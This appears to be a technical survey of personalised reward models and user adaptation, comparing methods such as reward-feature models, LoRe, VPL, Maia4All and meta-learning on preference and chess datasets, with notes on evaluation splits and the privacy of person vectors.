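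Two networks that started as copies of one language model may stay more similar than two that started from random weights. Either way, a builder can compare what the two networks predict for the same answers, even though their internal numbers have no common meaning.

An adaptive model avoids the problem by using one set of features for everyone. Each person, including a newcomer, is then a vector in the same space. If two people's vectors are close together, the model assigns similar rewards to any given answer for both of them. Averaging several people's vectors gives the average of their rewards, so the average vector is a sensible default.

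Naming the axes of that space is harder. Barreto and colleagues suggest reading each feature as a criterion that people use, but if an invertible matrix can mix the features without changing any prediction, a particular axis may not match any criterion people use. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* therefore reports only the complete reward direction of a person or a population, which such mixing does not affect.

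Even these directions are hard to label. In the same paper, two language models were given identical instructions to write contrasting examples of concepts such as fluency and repetition, and each model's examples of a concept were turned into a direction. The two directions for repetition pointed partly opposite ways, with a cosine of −0.25, although both sets of examples looked correct on inspection.

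### The reward-feature model

Barreto and colleagues built an adaptive reward model of this kind and tested it on simulated people. For an answer y to a question x, the reward for person h is

r_h(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), w_h⟩

where φ computes the shared features, w_h is the person vector, and the brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add". They used Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google DeepMind, and replaced its final layer with one output per feature. They then trained the whole network together with a vector for each rater.

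The questions and answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, with 60,829 pairs of answers for training and 985 for testing. Barreto and colleagues computed 13 properties of each answer, including its length, average word length, share of adverbs, alliteration and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the question. Each simulated rater likes or dislikes each property, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible raters, and always chooses the answer with the higher total. In the standard setting, there are 60 training raters, and each rater likes any given property with probability 0.7. The model never received the 13 properties and had to learn its own features from the choices.

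After training, Barreto and colleagues adapted the model to each of 500 held-out users. With 32 learned features, accuracy on the test pairs was as follows.

| Adaptation examples per user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The pooled model, which has no personalisation, was right 62.6% of the time. The adapted model beat it by about eight points with ten examples but did worse with five or fewer. Many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes can fit five choices, and the loss that Barreto and colleagues minimise has no term that pulls an uncertain vector toward the average rater. The figure for 30 examples is also uncertain, with a 99% confidence interval of almost eight points either way.

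Accuracy on new users rose as the number of training raters increased from 20 to 100, with roughly the same amount of data from each. Accuracy on the training raters tended to fall, because each additional rater adds choices that the same features must explain. The number of features mattered most when people disagreed. With 32 or more features, accuracy barely dropped as Barreto and colleagues made the population more diverse. Thirteen would have been enough if the model had found the original properties exactly, so a model that learns its features seems to need some extra ones.

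Another experiment drew the raters and the new users from different populations. Each new user liked a property with probability 0.65, while the probability for raters varied. The mismatch hurt both models, but it hurt the pooled model much more, especially as the raters' probability approached 0.5. At 0.5, raters have no shared preference for the pooled model to learn, though they vary in all 13 directions, as the diversity condition requires.

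#### Features learned without knowing who chose

In the most informative comparison, Barreto and colleagues built a control by freezing all but the last layer of the trained pooled model and fitting a new last layer to each of the 500 users from ten examples. The control adapts to each person much as the reward-feature model does, but its features come from training that ignored who made each choice. Adaptation raised the pooled model's accuracy only from 62.6% to 62.9%, while the reward-feature model reached 70.5%.

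Barreto and colleagues take this to mean that features learned without rater identity don't capture how people vary. That fits the cancellation argument. When raters disagree about a property, it doesn't help a pooled model predict the average choice, so training does little to preserve it.

However, the control also changes the number of weights fitted for each user. The pooled model's last layer has 1,024 inputs, so each user needed 1,024 weights from ten examples, while the reward-feature model needed 32. This difference may explain some of the gap. Reducing the pooled features to 32 before adapting them would separate the two explanations. Either way, a builder who trains one model on everybody and hopes to personalise its last layer later may find that the layer's features are of little use for this, and keeping an anonymous ID for each rater takes almost no effort.

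Learning more parameters at adaptation time didn't help either. When Barreto and colleagues froze Gemma and learned a small extra network together with the new users' vectors, accuracy was 55.4% with ten examples and 57.1% with a hundred. They also put ten of a user's past choices into the instructions of two 2024 language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and both predicted about as well as chance. Those models are old now, and their training would not have rewarded anything like the simulated tastes, such as a fondness for adverbs.

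These experiments favour the method in several ways. The simulated people never contradict themselves, so the within-person variance is zero. Their tastes are weighted sums of a few features, as the method assumes. Going by the standard settings, each training rater supplied about 3,200 choices, far more than the 50 in this report's running example.

#### Reward models in place of people

In a second test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of people. They had eight public reward models rank the UltraFeedback answers, and they took the scores of ten other reward models from PersonalLLM, a dataset in which reward models score the answers of several chatbots. Each reward model in turn served as the new user, with 50 adaptation examples, while the rest served as the raters. In most cases, the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both the pooled model and its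 adapted version.

This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because each reward model was a pooled model of many people's choices. The reward models therefore mostly agreed, and Barreto and colleagues had to remove every pair on which two or fewer of them differed from the majority. The test used the unusually divisive questions that were left and only seven or nine training raters. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with the real people behind the reward models, because averaging removed some of the differences between them. Tests on real people have so far not supported this.

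### LoRe, and what its results are worth

LoRe has almost the same form as the reward-feature model. Bose and colleagues freeze a pretrained reward model, take the 4,096 numbers it computes for each answer, and learn a linear map from those numbers to a few basis rewards. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of the basis rewards. The main difference is that LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

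That restriction limits what a small number of features can express. With one basis reward, everyone has a weight of 1, so the model is pooled. To represent someone who likes brevity and someone who dislikes it, LoRe needs two opposite basis rewards, while a model with signed weights needs only one. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* confirmed this on simulated people with opposing tastes. LoRe was right 50.9% of the time with one basis reward and 88.8% with two, while a signed model was right 89.0% of the time with one.

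Bose and colleagues reported large gains for LoRe over a pooled model. On PersonalLLM, they simulated 1,000 training users and 1,000 unseen users, each a random mixture of the dataset's ten reward models. With nine examples from each unseen user, LoRe reached 93.3% in the most diverse population, compared with 86.4% for the pooled model. On PRISM, with 643 real people in each group and fewer than four examples per person, LoRe reached 71.0% for unseen people and the pooled model 61.0%. On the Reddit summaries, with 20 seen and 20 unseen workers, LoRe reached 66.2% and the pooled model 60.0% when each training worker supplied 100 comparisons. With 150 comparisons per training worker, the gap shrank to 2.4 points (66.7% and 64.3%).

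We should treat these numbers with caution. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* reports a fault in the code released with LoRe. The code stored the chosen answer as plain text but the rejected one as a list. The rejected answer therefore reached the model in brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the winner from the punctuation. After the correction, LoRe's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the accuracy of the pretrained reward model it started from. According to the paper, private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the fault affected their published accuracies. The PRISM figure of 71.0% is well below 98%, so it's hard to tell how much of it the fault explains. The PersonalLLM test has a separate weakness, because its simulated people are built as mixtures of ten rewards, which is the form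 that LoRe assumes.

### Leaving room for peculiarities

Ten shared features can't describe a person who has ordinary tastes except for an intense dislike of exclamation marks, unless enough other people vary in the same way. *Sample-Efficient Personalization*, by Pal, Varshney and colleagues, therefore adds a correction for each person. The person's weights on the 1,000 inputs are the weights that the shared features imply plus this correction, which is zero for all but s of the inputs. Statisticians call such a correction sparse, and the whole model "low-rank plus sparse".

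The fitting algorithm alternates between updating each person's correction and setting its small entries to zero, refitting the person vectors, and refitting the shared features with everything else fixed. For a new person with q observations, the error from their own parameters is on the order of σ²(k + s)/q, compared with σ²d/q for a separate model. With k = 10 features, s = 5 exceptions and q = 50 observations, these errors are 0.3σ² and 20σ². Five exceptions therefore require about as much data as five more features would, but they can be different for every person.

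The model only makes sense if few people share any given exception. If thousands of people disliked exclamation marks, that dislike would itself be a shared feature, and the builder couldn't tell from the data whether to assign it to the shared features or to each person's corrections. Pal and colleagues therefore assume that no input appears in too many people's corrections. They also assume that each shared feature draws on many inputs.

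Their guarantee requires on the order of s + k³ observations per person and sdk⁴ in total. For this example, that means about 1,000 per person and 50 million overall, ignoring constants. Pal and colleagues say the total is roughly sk³ times the theoretical minimum, so the method may work with much less. But the proof doesn't cover 5,000 people with 50 observations each. It also assumes normally distributed inputs and a starting guess already fairly close to the right features.

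### Inferring the vector from past behaviour

The models described so far find a newcomer's vector by searching for the weights that best explain the newcomer's choices. A second network, called an encoder, can replace that search by computing the vector directly from the person's past behaviour.

An early example is *Machine Theory of Mind*, which Rabinowitz and colleagues published in 2018. They trained a network on the behavior of artificial agents moving around small grid worlds. The network compressed each agent's past episodes into a vector and used the vector to predict what the agent would do next. After training on a population of agents, it could make predictions about a new one from a few episodes. Because the agents were programs, the experiment didn't show that the method works for people.

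Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the idea to reward models. The encoder turns answer pairs that a person has already judged into a vector, which the reward model takes as input along with the answer it is scoring. Training adds noise to the vector. Bose and colleagues explain that this forces the reward model to give meaningful rewards across the whole space of vectors, not only at the training users' vectors.

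An encoder needs no fitting for a new person, but training it is harder because it has to learn how behaviour maps to tastes, and each person in the training data counts as only one example of that mapping, even with thousands of choices. Bose and colleagues, who built a competing method, tested VPL in a simulation on PersonalLLM with moderately diverse users. VPL was right 93.9% of the time for people seen in training but 84.1% for unseen people, below the 87.2% that a pooled model reached for the unseen group. VPL also improved little when unseen people supplied more examples.

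Barreto and colleagues found no such gap between VPL and their own reward-feature model, but they compared the two only on people seen in training. Poddar and colleagues had trained and tested VPL on the same four simulated raters, which are too few for a model to learn much about a new rater. Each rater judged answers by a single criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness. On a close reproduction of that test, the reward-feature model scored 61.6%, compared with VPL's published score of 61.5%.

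### How much of a learned reward is individual

An adaptive model can beat a pretrained reward model without personalising anything, simply because its shared part has learned what this particular population likes. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* separates the two contributions. It writes each person vector as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is person u's own deviation, with a separate penalty on the size of each part. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single reward for the whole population. The difference in accuracy between the full model and this reduced one is what the individual part contributes.

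On real data, the individual deviations did not detectably improve accuracy. The researchers used 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. The full model was about 3 points more accurate than the pretrained reward model, which scored 64.0%. Removing the individual deviations changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 points. The result was the same when the researchers weakened or removed the penalty on the deviations, and when they tested only people with at least 200 comparisons. The deviations gave no reliable gain on PRISM either, though people in that dataset supplied far less data.

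The result was the same for new people. The researchers learned the shared part from 140 people and fitted only a deviation for each of 60 others. With five comparisons, the fitted deviations lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and with up to 50 they never beat the population's reward. The population's reward was still 2.9 points better than the pretrained model for these new people, so sharing helped them by describing the group they came from.

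To test whether the method can find individual tastes when they exist, the researchers simulated 60 people with known, often opposite tastes. A single reward for everyone was right 52.2% of the time, while a reward fitted to each person was right 91.1% of the time. They also planted two opposing preferences in the real PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. So the method finds strong differences when they are present, but the researchers caution that it could still miss weaker ones or ones that take another form.

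Another reason for caution is that both checks planted the preferences directly in the numbers that the frozen reward model computes for each answer, which guarantees that those numbers contain the relevant information. They may not contain the information needed to predict real people's tastes. The frozen model is a standard reward model that doesn't distinguish between people, and a control by Barreto and colleagues suggests that features from such a model may lose whatever people disagree about. Barreto and colleagues trained their whole network with rater identities, while this study learned only linear combinations of frozen features. The null result on real people and the gain on simulated people may both be right, and training the features themselves on Community Alignment with each person's identity attached would test this directly.

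### Too few features and too many

With too few features, a model makes the same predictions for people who differ. If tastes vary in brevity and formality but the model has only one feature, training will make that feature the mixture of the two that explains the most choices, and the model can distinguish people only by how much they favor that mixture. More data doesn't help, since one weight per person can't represent two independent preferences.

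Adding features requires more data. In the example with 1,000 inputs and 5,000 people, a shared model with k features has 6,000k unknowns. At k = 42 the unknowns outnumber the observations, and at about k = 830 the shared model has as many unknowns as the 5,000 separate models. A new person adds k unknowns, so 50 observations from that person are too few once k passes 50, however much data the training people supplied.

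A model can split into separate models at a much smaller k if the shared network is flexible. Suppose there are 60 raters and 60 features. The network could use feature 1 to compute the first rater's reward, feature 2 to compute the second's, and so on, with all of each rater's weight on one feature. This would amount to 60 separate models, and would predict the raters well and newcomers badly. But a model with enough features to do this won't necessarily do it. Barreto and colleagues also trained a version with 128 features, in their standard setting of 60 raters, and its accuracy on new users kept rising slightly as those users supplied more examples.

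Penalties on the model may matter as much as the number of features. In the corrected comparison on Community Alignment, LoRe was right on 99.5% of its training pairs but only 61% of held-out pairs, 3.2 points worse than the pretrained reward model it started from. It nearly matched that model with a single basis reward and fell behind as more were added. Reward Basis Decomposition used the same data and up to 20 features, but it penalised large weights. It was right on only 72.5% of its training pairs and 67% of held-out pairs, and its gain was about the same however many features it used.

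## Fitting the shared model to a new person

The shared features have already been learned when a new person arrives, so the builder only has to find that person's vector. The choice of method depends mainly on how many observations the person has supplied. If there are none, the builder can use the population average or something already known about the person. With a few, the builder can look for similar people in the training data, show the model some examples, or fit the vector. Thousands of observations can justify retraining the whole model for one person.

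Chess is a good setting for comparing these options. The website Lichess publishes its games with the players' ratings, and some players have thousands of games. Predictions are also easy to score by checking whether the predicted move matches the one the player made.

### Before the newcomer supplies anything

Using the population average assumes that the newcomer is typical, so it works badly when people differ a lot.

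A known attribute lets the model compare a new person with just the people who share it. The Maia chess programs use a player's rating this way. The original Maia (2020) consists of nine neural networks, each trained on players at one skill level to predict the moves people make instead of the best moves. Maia-2 (2024) is a single network for all levels. It learns a vector for each of 11 rating bands, so it is an adaptive model whose vectors describe groups instead of individuals.

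*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues) tested both programs on 110 unseen players, ten from each band. Maia picked the player's actual move 51.3% of the time and Maia-2 51.5%. No program could get close to 100%, because a player who meets the same position twice may choose different moves. Gains of one or two points therefore mean more here than in most prediction tasks.

An attribute can't capture differences between people who share it. Maia-2 makes the same predictions for two players rated 1700, even if one attacks at every chance and the other defends. The attribute may also be unknown at first. Every new player on Lichess starts with a rating of about 1500, so the builder can't infer a new player's skill from that rating.

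### Starting from similar people

Tang and colleagues' own program, Maia4All, looks for known players who resemble the newcomer. The researchers chose 1,100 "prototype" players, the 100 most active in each band, and gave each one a vector of 128 numbers that started as a copy of the band's vector. They then trained these vectors and all the shared weights together on up to 100,000 positions per player, or about 2,500 games.

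Changing the shared weights matters because Maia-2 was trained with only 11 vectors. Nothing in that training required its predictions to change when a vector moved slightly. With 1,100 vectors, many of them for players of equal strength, the shared weights have to respond to finer differences.

A second network takes a set of moves, with the position before and after each one, and estimates the probability that each prototype made them. Maia4All runs this network on a newcomer's moves and averages the vectors of the most probable prototypes, weighted by probability. This assumes that some prototypes play like the newcomer and that a vector halfway between two players' vectors describes a player whose play is halfway between theirs.

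With vectors from matching on about 20 games and no further fitting, accuracy was 51.7%, hardly better than Maia-2. When Tang and colleagues instead used the newcomer's rating band to choose the vector, the retrained network reached only 50.1%, which is worse than Maia-2. This is probably because the shared weights had changed and the old band vectors no longer suited them. The original Maia-2 is therefore the better choice for someone with no games at all.

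When Tang and colleagues drew the prototypes from only one skill group, whether weak, middling or strong players, accuracy on unseen players fell. More prototypes cover more styles but are harder to tell apart.

Matching can also mislead, since its probabilities add up to 100% even when nobody in the training data resembles the newcomer. Tang and colleagues tried the same method on writers, with 100 prolific authors from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly older books, as prototypes. They fitted Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, to 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) from each of 30 less familiar authors. Compared with fitting the original model directly, the method lowered the average prediction loss slightly, from 2.772 to 2.757, but raised it for 8 of the 30, including the sociologist Franz Oppenheimer, whom the network had matched with H. G. Wells and Upton Sinclair.

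### Showing the model examples

A builder can also leave every weight unchanged and put a newcomer's past choices into the model's input. Group Preference Optimization trains a network to work this way, and Centaur, a language model fitted to psychology experiments, takes a participant's earlier choices as input when predicting the next one. The method assumes that training has taught the model to infer tastes from examples. If it hasn't, the examples may not help, as with the two general chatbots that Barreto and colleagues tested.

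A written description can replace the examples. SynthesizeMe uses a language model to infer a description of the person from their choices, and gives that description to the model that judges the answers. In the tests in *One Adapts to Any*, SynthesizeMe was right for unseen people in PRISM 63.4% of the time without further training and 64.5% with it, compared with 64.2% for a pooled model. People can also describe themselves. PRISM's participants wrote their own instructions for a chatbot, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that answers written with those instructions beat ordinary answers 61.9% of the time. Answers chosen by a reward fitted to five of the person's choices won 76.7% of the time. However, a language model made those choices and judged the answers, so the test measures agreement with a simulated person.

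Adding examples can also stop helping. VPL, which computes the vector with an encoder, scored 78% with five answers from a new simulated user and 80% with ten or twenty. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, which fits the vector by optimisation, scored 77%, 83% and 85% with the same numbers of answers. The encoder is faster, however. Lee and colleagues measured 0.2 milliseconds per person for VPL and 83 to 114 milliseconds for three methods that fit a vector by optimisation, not counting the time the language model takes to read the examples.

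### Fitting the vector, or all the weights

Fitting only the vector assumes that the shared features can describe the new person. Fine-tuning all the weights doesn't assume this, but it requires enough data to determine them. With too little data, the model memorises the person's examples and loses some of what it learned from everyone else.

In 2022, McIlroy-Young and colleagues fine-tuned the chess model Maia to individual players. According to Tang and colleagues, the fine-tuned models outperformed the original only for players with at least 5,000 games, and did worse than the original for players with 1,000. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take about 1,000 hours.

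Tang and colleagues compared several ways of using much less data on the 110 unseen players. They measured accuracy on the last 2,048 positions that each player reached in 2023.

| Method | About 20 games (800 positions) | About 500 games (20,000 positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 without fitting | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Maia-2, vector fitted from the skill band's vector | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Network retrained on prototypes, vector fitted from the skill band's vector | 52.5% | 53.1% |
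| Maia4All, vector fitted from similar prototypes | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Maia4All, all weights fitted | 53.0% | 54.0% |

Fitting a vector to the original Maia-2 adds less than half a point with 20 games and about the same with 500. Retraining on prototypes makes the same kind of fitting more useful, and its benefit grows with the newcomer's data, from 0.6 points at 20 games to 1.1 at 500. The benefit of the better starting vector shrinks, from 0.7 points at 20 games to less than 0.6 at 500, as we would expect, since a starting guess matters less once the person's own data can correct it.

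In the last two rows, freezing the shared weights is more accurate with 20 games, but updating them is more accurate with 500. The differences are only about 0.3 points, and Tang and colleagues give no error margins. Even if all 225,280 test positions were independent, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.1 points. The reversal fits the theory, but the experiment doesn't show where between 20 and 500 games it happens. Updating the shared weights also means storing a whole network for each player instead of 128 numbers.

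### How much data Maia4All saves

Tang and colleagues say that Maia4All is 250 times more data-efficient than earlier methods, because its gain from 20 games is similar to an older method's gain from 5,000. But they took the older method's figures from another study instead of running it themselves. That study used a different base model and different players, so the ratio of 250 doesn't come from a comparison under equal conditions.

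The comparison leaves out fine-tuning a separate model for each player because that needs far more games than the experiment used. But a builder would want to know what happens when all of Maia-2's weights are fine-tuned directly on 20 games from one player, and the table doesn't show this. In the closest comparison from the same experiment, fitting a vector to the original Maia-2 on 100,000 of the new player's positions gave 52.0% accuracy, while Maia4All reached 53.2% with 800. Part of the reason for the difference is that the original Maia-2 responds so little to changes in its vector.

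The figure of 20 games also excludes the prototypes' data. Up to 2,500 games from each of 1,100 players are needed before any newcomer can benefit. Lichess can easily supply them, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that newer fields may have no such records.

Tang and colleagues simulated a short history for each of the 110 unseen players by using only the first 800 of up to 100,000 positions, so these players were not really new to the site. Someone who plays thousands of games a year may have a more settled style than someone who has played 20 games in total. But the gap between the first and last games of the year makes this test harder, because a player's style can change over that time. A test on people who had just joined would show which effect is larger.

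### Choosing which questions to ask

Chess players make moves whether or not anyone is modelling them, but a chatbot's user has to answer questions, and some questions reveal more than others. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, reward factorization, chooses which questions to ask. Like LoRe, it gives each person weights on shared rewards. It fits a new person's weights by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

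After each answer, the method updates a table of how much it has learned in each direction,

H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + βI

The sum runs over the questions so far. For each one, d lists the differences between the two answers' feature scores, and p is the predicted probability that the person picks the first answer. β sets the strength of the penalty, and I is a table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A pair with even predicted odds contributes 0.25 to the learning, while one predicted with 88% confidence contributes only about 0.11. The next question's two answers should differ in the direction where H is smallest.

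Suppose the newcomer has judged four pairs of answers that differed by 1 in brevity and not at all in formality, and in each pair either answer was equally likely to be chosen. With β = 0.1, the entry of H for brevity is 4 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the entry for formality is only 0.1. The next pair should therefore contain one formal and one casual answer of about the same length. A language model can write such a pair on request.

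In Shenfeld and colleagues' test, 15 questions chosen by the method were as useful as more than 40 random ones. However, the questions can't cover features that the shared model lacks.

One test of reward factorization used 28 volunteers, and the others used language models in place of users. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. Each of the last 15 pairs contained an ordinary answer from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a version of that answer personalised for the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). However, no volunteer compared it with a version personalised for somebody else, so some of the 67% could come from changes that most people like rather than from the fit to each volunteer.

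The same method can do badly without chosen questions. Lee and colleagues gave it nine fixed comparisons from each of 1,000 unseen simulated users with very diverse tastes. It was right 81.1% of the time, while a pooled model was right 90.5% of the time. It was right 94.4% of the time for users in its training data, so the shared features worked and the failure came from fitting new users. The penalty may be part of the reason, because it pulls uncertain weights toward zero, while partial pooling would pull them toward the average person's weights.

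### Learning where to start

*One Adapts to Any* addresses this problem by learning the starting weights, w₀. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt well rather than only to predict well. Each training step uses data from two people. For each person, the method adjusts a copy of w₀ with one gradient step on 10% of that person's data, moving the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the loss. It then measures the adjusted copy's loss on the other 90% and changes w₀ and the shared rewards to reduce this loss.

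The average person vector is a good starting point if no adaptation follows. Meta-learning instead optimizes the starting point, w₀, to give the best predictions after a small amount of adaptation. A newcomer's weights move only one or a few small steps from w₀, so they stay close to what suits the population, which has much the same effect as partial pooling.

Training also gives more weight to people whom the adapted model predicts badly. A person whose loss is 0.5 above the median in the current group gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. Putting nearly all the weight on the people who are hardest to predict lowered overall accuracy and didn't help those people either.

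For unseen people in PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling was right 64.9% of the time and the pooled model 64.2%. On the Reddit summaries, with 20 unseen annotators who each supplied 50 comparisons, the figures were 69.0% and 67.8%. The paper also reports slightly higher accuracies with a newer pretrained reward model, but most of the competing methods didn't use it. When the researchers fitted each person's weights independently, without the good starting point that meta-learning provides, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below that of the pooled model, which isn't personalised.

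It is less clear how much of the remaining gain comes from personalization. The method uses only two shared rewards, and using one lowers accuracy only slightly. With one shared reward, everyone with a positive weight gets the same rankings, so most of the gain may come from a better reward for the whole population, as Reward Basis Decomposition found on other data.

On PRISM, the 10% of unseen people with the lowest accuracy averaged 37.9% with the extra weight on hard cases and 37.2% without it. Chance could produce averages this far below 50% even if the model doesn't get these people's tastes backwards. Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM has about nine test pairs per person. With that few pairs, the unluckiest tenth would average about 37% even if the model's true accuracy were 65% for everybody.

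### Keeping track of uncertainty

A fitted vector doesn't show how uncertain it is, whether it comes from three comparisons or three hundred. Lee and colleagues' method, variational reward factorization, instead describes each person by a normal distribution, which has a centre and a spread.

An encoder turns each comparison into a distribution, and the method multiplies these distributions together. In one dimension, suppose one comparison gives a distribution centred at 1 with a variance of 1, and another gives one centred at 3 with a variance of 4. The combined centre is (1/1 + 3/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 1.4, which is closer to the centre of the more certain comparison, and the combined variance is 1 / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8. The method then compares the combined distribution with several shared distributions, each with its own reward, and gives more weight to the rewards whose distributions are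 closer to it.

If those rewards disagree about a pair, the prediction moves toward 50%. Suppose a person puts equal weight on two rewards, where one is 3 higher for the first answer and the other is 1 higher for the second. The average difference is 1, which would normally mean a 73% probability that the person prefers the first answer. The two differences have a variance of 4, so the method divides their average by √(1 + 4π/8), or about 1.6, and the probability falls to 65%.

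The combined variance does not reflect whether the comparisons agree. In the example, it would still be 0.8 if the two comparisons pointed to −10 and 10. Disagreement can only show up indirectly, for example when the centre falls between several shared distributions and the weights spread across them.

With nine comparisons from each unseen person, the method reached 95.1% accuracy on PersonalLLM's very diverse simulated users, and the pooled model reached 90.5%. PersonalLLM's simulated tastes favour this kind of model, as they did LoRe. For 623 unseen people in PRISM, with about ten comparisons each, the method reached 61.6%, compared with 60.2% for the pooled model and 60.8% for the best competing method. Computing a new person's weights takes 0.6 milliseconds because the encoder reads their comparisons only once. The method's probabilities were also more trustworthy on PRISM, where the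 average gap between how confident the predictions were and how often they were right was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model.

### Using responses that nobody has judged

Chatbot answers are easy to generate, but judgements from a particular person are scarce. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to turn unjudged answers into extra training data for each person. Their model predicts whether the person would like an answer, and they train it on its confident predictions along with the real comparisons.

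Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Suppose that, for one person, the model scores two answers to one question 101 and 100, and two answers to another question 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, but it scores the rejected answer in the first pair far above the chosen answer in the second. An unjudged answer has no other answer to be compared with, so its score is meaningful only if scores are comparable across questions. Xu and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the mean of each pair toward zero, which would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5.

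For each person, the method then estimates how often they chose an answer when it had a given score. With a threshold of 0.8, it labels unjudged answers as liked if the estimate is above 80% and as disliked if it is below 20%, and discards the rest. It then retrains the model and repeats the process. A new person still has to supply some real comparisons, because the relation between scores and liking differs from person to person.

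For unseen people, PerSPL had the highest average accuracy in all the main tests. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, it reached 81.0% with 12 comparisons from each of 19 unseen people, and LoRe came next at 78.4%. Both figures varied by more than two points between runs. On the Reddit summaries, with 50 comparisons per unseen annotator, PerSPL reached 70.1% and Meta Reward Modeling 69.8%.

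But the unjudged answers contribute little of this for new people. Xu and colleagues also trained the model on real comparisons alone, in four settings on the Reddit summaries and HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers with simulated users. Adding the unjudged answers and the penalty raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.9 points for people in the training data, but by only 0.1 to 0.7 points for new people, which is about as much as accuracy varied between runs. Without the penalty, the guesses lowered accuracy for new people from 69.6% to 62.5% in one Reddit setting.

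Unjudged answers may help more when the real comparisons are unreliable. When Xu and colleagues reversed a fifth of the labels from simulated users, adding unjudged answers raised overall accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%. The gain shrank to 0.7 points when all the unjudged answers came from chatbots absent from the labelled data.

### Comparing the methods on the same annotators

Three of these studies used the Reddit summaries with 20 annotators for training and 20 unseen ones. The accuracies below are for the unseen annotators in the setting with 150 comparisons from each training annotator and 50 from each unseen one.

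| Study | Pooled model | LoRe | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One Adapts to Any* | 68.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | 65.2% | 67.7% | 70.3% |

The pooled models differ by almost eight points, far more than any method gains over LoRe. Lee and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, while the other two studies used frozen features from a much larger pretrained reward model. For this task, the starting model seems to matter more than the adaptation method.

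The table also shows that a large lead over a pooled model can mislead when the pooled model is weak. PerSPL beats its pooled model by five points, but that model is only 0.6 points better than the pretrained reward model it builds on. *One Adapts to Any* got 68.2% from a pooled model with an older version of the same features. PerSPL's lead over that result would be about two points.

### Who holds the vector

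A person vector can be sensitive even though it is only a short list of numbers. Given 800 moves by one of 1,100 players, Maia4All's matching network identified the player with 89% accuracy, compared with less than 0.1% for a random guess. The network had already trained on other games by those players, so the result doesn't show that it could identify a stranger. Tang and colleagues also didn't test identification from the vectors themselves. But a newcomer's vector summarises the same kind of moves, and vectors fitted with the same frozen weights are comparable, so someone who held vectors from two accounts could check whether they were close enough to suggest one player. Builders should therefore treat a vector as personal data, even if they store it without a name.

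One precaution is to keep the vector on the person's own device. *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization* (Pillutla, Malik and colleagues, 2022) studies how to train a model this way. In each round, a server sends the current shared weights to randomly selected devices. Each device updates its personal weights on its own data, then updates its copy of the shared weights. It sends back only the shared weights, which the server averages. Updating the two parts in turn worked slightly but consistently better than updating them together.

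Besides a vector, the personal part can be the network's first or last layers, or small modules inserted between shared layers. Pillutla and colleagues found that a small personal part gave most of the benefit of personalising the entire model. Personalising the entire model can require twice as much memory, because each device stores both a personal copy and the shared one.

Someone who joins after training doesn't need to send anything if their device can run the model. The device can download the frozen shared part, fit the vector and make its own predictions. If the model is too large for the device, the device has to send the vector to the server to get personal predictions. People who take part in training give up somewhat more privacy, because the shared weights their devices return depend on their data and may reveal something about it.

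Pillutla and colleagues found that personalising the model on each device improved predictions on average but made them worse on some devices, whether they personalised all of the model or only part of it. Two standard protections against overfitting, penalising large weights and randomly switching off parts of the network during training, didn't solve the problem.

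## Testing a model on people it has not seen

A builder with data from 500 people can estimate how well a model will work for newcomers by setting some of the 500 aside and treating them as newcomers. The builder divides the people into groups before doing anything else with their data. For example, 350 people could go into a training group, 75 into a tuning group and 75 into a test group. The builder fits the shared part of the model to the training group's data, then uses the tuning group to choose settings that fitting does not determine, such as the number of features or the size of a penalty. The builder does not use the test group's data until those choices are final.

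The builder must then make a second split, within each test person's data. If a person has marked 50 pairs, 20 can serve as adaptation examples and the other 30 as test observations. The builder adapts the model to the first 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 examples and measures accuracy on the same 30 pairs each time. The average results over the test people form a curve. Its value at zero examples shows how good the shared part is alone, and its slope shows how much a person's own data add. Measuring accuracy at only one number of examples can mislead, since Barreto and colleagues' model beat the pooled model with ten examples but lost to it with five. When observations have an order in time, the adaptation examples should come before the test observations, as in Tang and colleagues' chess test, because a real system can learn only from past data.

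### When the model recognises the person

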